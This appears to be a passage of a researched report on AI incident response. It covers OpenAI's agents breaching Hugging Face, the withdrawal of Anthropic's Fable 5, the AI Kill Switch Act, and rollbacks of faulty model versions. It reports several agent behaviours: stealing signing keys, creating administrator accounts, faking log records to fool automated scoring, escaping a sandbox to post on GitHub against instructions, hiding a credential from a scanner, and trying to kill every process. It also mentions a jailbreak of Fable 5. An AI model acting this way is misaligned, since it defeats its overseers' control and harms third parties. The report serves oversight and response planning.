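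The boundaries between noticing, deciding and executing are rough. OpenAI hasn't said when a person first understood the alert, so some of the five and a half hours should count as noticing. The starting point could also be set later. Noticing took eleven and a half days counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, or a little over eight counting from the first disclosure at Hugging Face. Deciding and executing together took at most 36 hours, so noticing took more than five times as long even by the shorter count.

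These response times also come from OpenAI itself. METR's researchers worked on the company's premises for six days, but their remit covered only the agents' behaviour, not how OpenAI investigated and responded. Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the attack, but not OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May or June.

Even the fast part of the response was slow compared with the agents. At 00:55 on 20 July, 12 hours and 52 minutes after the alert, OpenAI's responders deleted the administrator account that an agent had created the previous afternoon. The agents had needed about as long to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze counts 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. If a response came five and a half hours after an alert, agents working at that rate would take nearly 1,800 actions in the meantime.

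The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, the incident of 5 July began on a Sunday, and the alert of 19 July also came on a Sunday, which can't have helped. Attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

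### What the clean-up found

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six running programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 package-server storage areas that had served as message boards. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

Agents had also stored files outside the company, using an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved those files before removing them, and its staff found credentials for Hugging Face among them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out that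 its own models were responsible. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it might have taken much longer to make the connection.

Material that agents left behind had already caused trouble by then. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens. They left the key, and code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, agents running a different internal model used both to make themselves administrators again. Shutting down every copy of the original model on 14 July would still have left the key and code usable by the next model.

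A search for anything a model left behind depends on accurate logs. METR found that about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined contained records that the agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. The faked records were aimed at the test's automated scoring, not at human investigators, and OpenAI maintains that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors read. The volume of logs can also slow a search. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender's logs from an attacker's requests. It finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, and it advises others to have one ready.

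### Locking away the weights

Securing the weights took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the internal model's family and locked down its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the model and others derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 25 July order may have extended the halt to the derived models, or the staff may have been too optimistic on 23 July.

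On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which its staff had overlooked because hardly anyone was using it. The announcement may have been accurate about the model itself, but the other checkpoint had stayed available for six days after the family was locked down. Low use doesn't make a checkpoint much safer, since one person could launch thousands of agents from it.

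OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This was practical because few people used these models. It would hardly have been practical for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were paying for, though that model's agents had also taken part in the attack. For models of that capability, OpenAI tightened the test environments and the monitoring.

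### Stopping a whole class of work

Right after the incident, OpenAI halted tool-using inference in its research clusters, which affected much more than ExploitGym. It chose which jobs to stop based on what they could do, regardless of team or model.

A halt this broad also stops many jobs that aren't involved, and OpenAI needed weeks to restore some of them. But responders don't have to work out which jobs are involved while the agents are still active. On 20 July, OpenAI didn't yet know how far the agents had got, so a narrower halt would have relied on guesses. It first blocked outbound network access for all of these jobs, and later removed the package server from the environment.

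OpenAI is now building tools that can find and stop test runs across the company by task or by type of job or agent. Responders presumably lacked such tools on 19 July, when they stopped the active runs and separately disabled ExploitGym across the research environment.

### An earlier pause of internal access

OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a result OpenAI announced around May. It was probably not the model behind the attack, because according to Willison that model's training began only on 11 June.

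A small group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI hadn't predicted from its tests. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. In another task, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access.

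OpenAI closed the GitHub post soon after it appeared, but other people had already read it. Six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited the method, including one from an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method left behind was harmless and useful to people working on the benchmark, but within hours OpenAI could no longer recall it. The same would have been true of something dangerous.

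During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One miss was an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out.

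OpenAI restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July and hasn't disclosed how long the pause lasted. The company reasonably presents the episode as a case for starting small, since limited use under monitoring let it find the faults and stop. But under the new monitor, the person who wants the task finished decides how to respond to a warning, and may be the one most tempted to dismiss it.

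More importantly, OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards off during the ExploitGym tests that caused the next incident. It published its account of the earlier pause on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### Would the 30-minute rule have helped?

OpenAI aims to alert teams within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging an activity. Under its August rule, teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the alert. So at most an hour should pass between detection and the pause.

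The monitoring is compulsory for all RL training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored many of its RL runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests.

If the teams had received the alert as a page at 12:03 on 19 July and followed the rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, five hours earlier than they did. That would have been before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took over the underlying machine at 15:59.

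By 19 July, Hugging Face had already suffered the damage. OpenAI argues that its new monitoring would have caught the activity much sooner and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach means the first disclosure, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July and the pause by 05:08, about four and a half hours before an agent found the 14 working Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use. If it means the first command on a Hugging Face server, the page would have come about half a day later, after the agents had the credentials but before they had got anything out of the company's servers.

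OpenAI studied this incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, then tested the improved monitors on the same incident, so they were bound to do well. The test doesn't measure how well they would have detected behaviour nobody had seen before, and the next incident will probably look different.

The alert of 27 June is a harder test for the rule, because the system raised an alert and people looked at it. They correctly worked out what the agents were doing, so they could not have called it a false alarm, and the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule makes stopping the default and requires responders who want to continue to prove their case, which is better than asking someone on a Saturday whether a test is worth interrupting.

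However, the rule applies only to alerts the system puts in the top category, and the same reasoning that let the run continue in June could lead someone to put alerts from hacking tests in a lower one. Someone can also end a pause too early. On 5 July, OpenAI stopped the agents and took away their credentials, but the agents were back on the internet within three days. A faster pause followed by the same restart would have helped very little, because the people in charge didn't yet understand what they were restarting.

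Better communication inside OpenAI might have saved more time than any deadline. A team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on when staff must report such behaviour, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules may be more valuable than the 30-minute deadline, but it is much harder to check whether staff follow them.

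OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. The argument for this is that agents act quickly and many alerts arrive on weekends. The main argument against it is that hacking tests set off alarms by design, so an automatic stop might end so many legitimate tests that researchers would press for exceptions.

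## Cutting off access to a hosted model

Every customer request to a hosted model passes through systems run by the developer or a partner company, and blocking any one of them stops the request. A developer can therefore cut off all its customers in an evening, although partner companies run some of the systems and a developer often doesn't know who its users are. Finding every copy inside the developer's own network can take longer. OpenAI found a forgotten copy in its network ten days after the alert in July.

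The best publicly documented withdrawal is that of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released both on 9 June, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was generally available to customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model.

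### From the request to the weights

Suppose a programmer has written a tool that asks Fable 5 to review code. The tool sends Anthropic's API the code, the name of the model, and a key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Anthropic's systems check the key. A routing layer then looks up the model's name and forwards the request to machines that have its weights loaded, and they generate the answer.

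Each stage offers a place to cut:

| Place of the cut | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Account or key | one customer's requests, for every model | the same person using another account or a reseller |
| Model name in the routing layer | everyone's requests by that route | requests by other routes; the weights stay loaded |
| Servers running the weights | all use of the model on those machines | copies on other companies' machines |
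| Partner cloud | use through that partner | use through the developer and its other partners |

Changing the routing layer is usually the quickest way to cut off all users, since it takes little more than a change of settings, and the developer can reverse it just as easily. Shutting down the servers takes longer but also stops requests that arrive by routes the developer forgot to block. A developer in a hurry would probably change the routing first, then shut down the servers.

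One model can have several names, and blocking one does not block the others. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that the company's coding tool identifies a model by a plain name on Anthropic's API, by an Amazon resource identifier on Amazon's cloud, by a deployment name on Microsoft's and by a version name on Google's.

The partner clouds also have their own accounts and keys. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through its own Bedrock service and through a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers use Claude through an existing Azure account, with Azure's authentication and billing, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Anthropic presumably can't cancel a key that Microsoft issued and has to ask Microsoft to do it.

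Companies that build the model into a product are further removed from the developer, as are gateways, which forward requests to many developers' models. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes how that gateway cut off access. The gateway deactivated Fable 5 on both of its routes to the model, Anthropic and Bedrock, returned a clear error to anyone who requested the model by name, and excluded it from automatic model selection.

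### Sessions and agents in the middle of a task

A long conversation with a model is a series of separate requests, and the user's software normally sends the transcript so far with each one. Withdrawing the model therefore doesn't erase the conversation. An answer in progress may finish or break off, depending on whether the operator lets the servers complete their current work, but the next request fails either way.

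Cutting off access can cause more trouble when an agent is partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new system in batches of 10, with one request to the model for each batch. After the thirtieth request, it starts a program to copy the next 10 records, and the model becomes unavailable while the program is running. The program finishes because it runs on the customer's machine. But the thirty-first request, in which the model would have checked the result and started the next batch, returns an error. The customer is left with 300 records in the new system and 200 in the old.

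Many agents have a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first doesn't respond. OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, moves straight to the user's configured fallback if the error clearly identifies a missing or retired model, according to *Model failover* in its documentation. If the error is ambiguous, OpenClaw may try the user's other credentials first, and if there is no fallback it shows the user the error. A developer can therefore spare its customers some trouble by wording the error clearly. In its error for Fable 5, Anthropic told callers that the model was not available and to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

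The replacement model then has to work out what its predecessor had finished. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that when OpenClaw retries an interrupted turn, it keeps the existing transcript and tells the agent to inspect interrupted actions before repeating any. Without that check, the replacement might copy the same batch of records twice or, worse, make the same payment twice.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can try up to three backup models in order, but Digital Applied (2026) notes that the switch lasts for only one turn, and the next message goes to the original model first. This suits an overload that passes in minutes. In a withdrawal that lasts weeks, every turn starts with a failed request, and once the model comes back, work returns to it without anyone deciding to switch back.

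Some companies chose a replacement model for their customers. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). In Anthropic's own products, new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter of Claude Marketplaces, while API calls failed.

When a model is withdrawn, its users can move to other models and increase the load on them. IsDown (2026), a site that copies companies' status notices, lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm Eastern on 12 June, four minutes after one developer's test first showed that Fable 5 was gone. It lists four more incidents involving Opus 4.8 over the next four days, and none on 10 or 11 June. Extra load is a plausible cause, but so is the newness of Opus 4.8, which had been out for only two weeks.

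### The evening of 12 June

A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department. It followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern and did not specify the security concern.

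| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | one developer can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 pm | the API answers the developer's test for the last time | 4 h 36 min |
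| 9:59 pm | the API refuses the test | 4 h 38 min |
| 11:04 pm | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 4:25 am, 13 June | the web-hosting company Netlify reports that requests are failing | 11 h 4 min |

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The thirty-seventh attempt returned an error, so his access ended about 4 hours 37 minutes after the government's order.

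That figure is accurate to within a minute or so for one account using one route. Large services often introduce changes gradually, so other customers may have lost access well before or after he did. The log also doesn't cover the Claude app or the partner clouds. The cut it records was probably made in the routing layer. The last two successful requests took four or five seconds each and the refused request took one, which suggests that the refused request never reached a model. The machines may have kept the weights loaded long after that.

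The 4 hours 37 minutes also includes the time Anthropic needed to read the letter, decide what it required, write a public statement and contact its partners. Nobody outside the company knows when it gave the internal instruction to shut the models off. The instruction presumably came before the status notice, which IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts at 8:50 pm. If so, Willison's account lost access at least 69 minutes after the instruction, and possibly much longer.

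For those 69 minutes, Anthropic's status page listed the models as suspended while at least one customer was still using one of them. A developer's announcement is therefore not enough to confirm that access has ended.

The shutdown stopped the model from answering but did less to prevent the behaviour that had prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, to which many users had just moved, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, later agreed that the safeguards were very strong, but that is a separate question from whether other models could do the same things.

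### Why an order about foreign nationals ended access for everyone

The government barred only foreign nationals from accessing the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied inside the country because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export".

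The order restricted access by citizenship, which Anthropic had no reliable way to verify in real time. An email address and a payment card don't reveal it. Many API customers are also businesses with users of their own, and a software firm that serves 50,000 people through one key appears to Anthropic as one account. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses that evening, but that would have left access open to an Indian engineer in Seattle, which the order forbade, and cut off an American in Paris, whose access it allowed.

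Steptoe notes that Anthropic would have needed licences covering every affected foreign national to keep the models available. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government approved a narrower cutoff for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations. Only a small number of vetted partners had ever had access, so the company and the government could agree on a list. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model selectively has to collect the relevant facts about its customers in advance, and customers may not welcome the questions.

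The order raised the same problem inside the company. Anthropic did not explain in either of its two posts how it dealt with its own foreign staff, or whether its American staff kept using the models.

### How fast the clouds removed and restored the model

AWS posted its notice at 1:26 am on 13 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The copy gives no time zone, but it is probably UTC, so the Eastern time would be 9:26 pm on 12 June. That fits the 12 June date given with the same statement in Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. It didn't report when it had finished, so access through Bedrock may have ended before or after access through Anthropic's own API.

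Google and Microsoft seem to have published no times. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June, but not its removal three days later or its return. Companies that sell access indirectly gave more information. GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, saying that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant.

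The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. During that time, Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

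Anthropic announced that its own services would regain Fable 5 on 1 July, and that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". Any delay at Amazon lasted hours at most. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model responding at 15:50 Japanese time on 1 July, which was 2:50 am in New York. Anthropic didn't say what time its own services regained the model, so Bedrock may have had it first.

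The model's return to Bedrock was uneven. Classmethod, a Japanese consultancy, got answers by one route. A second route returned internal errors in one region and an error about data-retention settings in another, and a third returned "model not found" errors in all five regions tried. The suspension may not explain all of this, because the firm had never tested the third route before and the retention error may have come from the firm's own settings. Amazon's catalogue listed the model as "active" in all five regions, so checking whether a model is available requires sending it a request, as Willison did.

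The model's return within hours suggests that AWS never deleted the weights and had only stopped sending requests to them. That would be a sensible choice for a halt that both companies hoped to end soon. If so, only settings kept customers from using the model for those 18 days.

Resellers restored access at different times. Vercel had told its gateway customers that it did not know if or when access would return (Vercel, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). It restored the model on 1 July (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Notion closed its incident at 6:08 pm Eastern the same day, about 15 hours after Classmethod's test. Netlify had marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June (Pingoru, 2026, *Netlify incident*), more than two weeks before anyone could use the model again.

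### Government and classified networks

Some customers use models in places that are harder to reach than an ordinary cloud. In September 2026 AWS (2026) began offering Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, in GovCloud, its separate region for US government work. Withdrawing the model there would take AWS one more step, but AWS still runs the machines.

On a classified network with no link to the internet, the developer can't send a command to the model or see whether anyone is using it. Someone with the right clearance has to shut it down on site, and the developer has to rely on the customer to confirm it. The developer could build in a permit that must be renewed, say, every seven days. A copy would then stop within a week of the developer's decision, even if nobody on the network cooperated. But it would also stop if a renewal failed to arrive, and an armed force is unlikely to accept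 a tool that might switch itself off during an operation.

Replacing a model that officials already rely on takes far longer than switching it off. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he allowed up to six months for the Defense Department and other agencies that had built them into their work. Anthropic challenged the government's action in court. The six months allowed is hundreds of times as long as the evening in June, though the change itself may have taken a different amount of time. Agencies need the extra time to find another model, adapt software to it, test it and get approval to use it on sensitive data.

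### Customers who depend on one model

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn in June, so few customers can have depended on it, and most could go back to whatever they had used before. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more damage.

Developers normally warn customers before they retire a model. Google Cloud announced on 8 July that it would shut down xAI's Grok 4.1 models on 20 August, which gave customers 43 days to move to another model. Customers using two of Google's own preview models for generating images had 50 days. In an emergency, customers have to make the same move after the model has gone.

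Steptoe concludes that a firm shouldn't depend on a single tool or model for anything critical. The research firm Forrester adds in *Total Recall* that a service contract no longer determines whether a model will be available, because governments now treat frontier models as a matter of national security. The easiest protection is a second model from the same developer, which was enough in June because Anthropic's other models kept running. It would not have helped against the February order, which covered everything Anthropic sold. Protection against an order like that requires a model from another company, tested in advance on the customer's own tasks.

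Customers also have some of the evidence that a halt has worked. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to record when their access ended and which model replaced it, and to check whether any of their suppliers could still route requests to a suspended model. A developer can't easily find this out itself, particularly if the supplier reaches the model through a partner cloud.

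Withdrawing a model can hurt people who use it to make others safer. According to Steptoe, security leaders led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. The partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access for at least two weeks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping access open for pre-approved customers, but this works only if the developer already has a list of them and the order allows exceptions.

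### The AI Kill Switch Act as a checklist

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They cited the June suspension as one reason, complaining that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended.

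The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a useful list of what a complete shutdown of a hosted model involves, even if it never becomes law. The first four rows below are abilities the bill would require companies to maintain. The last three are duties that would follow an emergency order.

| Requirement in the bill | What happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | not public; refused requests show only that customers couldn't reach the model |
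| End user access | done on Anthropic's API within 4 h 38 min for one account; times for most partners unknown |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | impossible by nationality; later done by organisation for Mythos 5 and by type of request for Fable 5 |
| Shut the system down | not public |
| Preserve the weights and usage records | the weights survived, since the same model returned |
| Notify operators and users | done through a public statement, status pages and error messages |
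| Confirm to the government, which then audits | no public confirmation or audit |

Listing "stop inference" separately from "end user access" is a good idea, because a developer can do either without the other. After users lose access, the model could still process queued jobs or serve the developer's own staff. The bill doesn't explain what "shut down" adds. A reasonable reading would include stopping scheduled jobs, automatic restarts and copies held on standby.

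Under the bill, officials would also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model's responses, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The new classifier Anthropic trained in June is close to disabling one capability. Had it been ready on 12 June, the government might have accepted it instead of a withdrawal, though nothing in the letter suggested that.

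The list sets no deadline and requires only that a company carry out the accompanying duties "as soon as practicable". A large cloud partner might count as a covered company and have to maintain its own off-switch, but a small gateway would not. The list also doesn't cover programs that an agent has already started on a customer's machine, like the one copying records in the example above.

The emergency power would probably not have applied to either of the incidents that the sponsors cite. It requires a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard in a test and harmed nobody. The Hugging Face break-in caused harm, but it began in a test. The duty to maintain an off-switch would apply whether or not an incident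 had occurred.

The bill's biggest change would be the audit. Officials would have to verify a shutdown through usage data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. In June the public had status notices and the log of one developer's script, and neither could show what was happening on the machines that held the weights.

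## Replacing a deployed model with an earlier version

A developer that withdraws a faulty model can sometimes offer customers an earlier one. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it pointed customers to the older Opus 4.8. If an update introduced the fault, the developer can also restore the previous version for everyone. How long this takes depends on which part of the service has the fault and whether the old version is still running somewhere.

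### Rolling out in stages, and back again

Developers seldom switch all their users to a new version at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first runs automated tests on a ChatGPT update, has expert staff try it, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test to look at their ratings and usage. Anthropic's engineers first deploy changes to small "canary" groups, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). After that, a developer can move traffic over in steps, perhaps 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and stop if errors rise.

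A rollback follows the same steps in reverse. If the old version is still loaded on its own servers, operators only have to change the routing, which takes minutes. But keeping it loaded is expensive. If a service needs 1,000 servers with eight chips each, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a full second set for the old version would cost $480,000 a day. A developer might pay that for a day or two after a launch, but probably not for a month.

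Once the servers that kept the earlier version loaded have been reassigned, the operators have to load its weights onto the machines that now run the new version. If the weights take up 500 GB and each server reads 1 GB per second, loading takes a little over eight minutes. Converting all the servers at once would interrupt the service, so the operators work in batches. For each batch, they let the servers finish their current answers, load the old weights, send test questions and return the servers to use. With 1,000 servers, batches of 100 and half an hour per batch, the rollback takes five hours, provided the service can run on 900 servers.

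A rollback requires less understanding than a repair because engineers need to know which change caused the fault, but not why.

### Which part is at fault

A hosted model's answers depend on more than its weights. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Filters check requests and answers, and serving software runs the model on the chips.

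A system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is only text, and a new one can take effect with the next request. In February 2025, users of X found an instruction telling xAI's chatbot Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted it "immediately" once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

A fault in the weights takes longer to undo than one in the prompt, because the earlier weights have to be loaded back onto the servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's argument that a prompt can't switch off flattery once training has put it into the weights. OpenAI used a prompt as a stopgap against this fault and maintains that it removed much of the harm. Both can be right, because a prompt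 can suppress the flattery without removing it from the weights.

Filters are often separate, smaller models, so a developer can replace one or adjust its threshold without changing the main model. But undoing a filter also reopens any vulnerability it closed. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks some harmless coding requests, but going back to the previous safeguards would let the technique that Amazon's researchers found work again. No developer seems to have published a timeline for undoing a faulty filter.

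A fault in serving software can degrade several models at once, or one model on only some machines. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimisations, so engineers may have to deploy a fix to each platform separately.

### How long the documented cases took

These times come from the companies' own accounts:

| Case | Faulty part | Released | Recognised | Undone | Release to undone |
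|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | weights | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | about 5 days |
| Grok on X | instructions | 7 July 2025, 11 pm | morning of 8 July | bot switched off at 3:13 pm on 8 July | 16 hours |
| Claude, misrouted requests | routing | 5 August 2025 | between late August and 4 September | 16 September; 18 September on Amazon Bedrock | 42 to 44 days |
| Claude, corrupted output | server settings | 25 August 2025 | by 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
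| Claude, dropped words | serving code | 25 or 26 August 2025 | by 4 September | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | default setting | 4 March 2026 | users complained soon after | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code, forgotten reasoning | product software | 26 March 2026 | not reported | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short answers | system prompt | 16 April 2026 | by 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

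An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The rollout began on Thursday and finished on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began the full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. The Decoder reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

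The staged rollout had worked as designed but missed the fault, because users in the A/B test liked the flattering version. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery. Counting from the rollout, the company took three days to notice the problem, but some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company decided to launch anyway.

Grok's fault came from its instructions, not its weights. According to xAI's statement, reposted on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, a software update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the bot that answers posts on X. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, and Grok began to echo users' hate speech. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 pm, at least three hours later.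 The update had been live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also reports.

Deleting the instructions would have taken minutes, but xAI first had to find them. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, a method called ablation, and traced the behaviour to three lines. They then deleted all the added instructions and replayed the posts that had triggered the replies. xAI was right to switch off the bot during the search, though it could have done so that morning. Other services using Grok models stayed up.

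Prompts are also easy to break. According to Babuschkin, one employee made the February change. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised prompt change that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies, which the rollback itself couldn't remove.

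### Why Anthropic needed weeks

Anthropic's faults in August 2025 were much harder to see. From 5 August, its routing layer sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.

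Meanwhile, a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third fault sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices. A workaround for another bug had hidden this fault since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that other bug.

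User reports were contradictory, and Anthropic's standard evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't connect the jump to the load change made that day. Undoing that change would probably have reduced misrouting to about its earlier level within hours, even if no one understood the original bug.

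Anthropic had a fix for the routing on 4 September, but the fix took another 12 days to reach its own services and Google's cloud, and 14 to reach Amazon's. Anthropic hasn't explained the delay. The two-week wait is the longest execution time in the table that can be separated from the time spent finding the cause. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the repair was due to be complete on Amazon's cloud.

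Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made to Claude Code within six weeks in 2026, each affecting different users. The first worked as intended. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and took 34 days to accept that users preferred slower, better answers. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn after that. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

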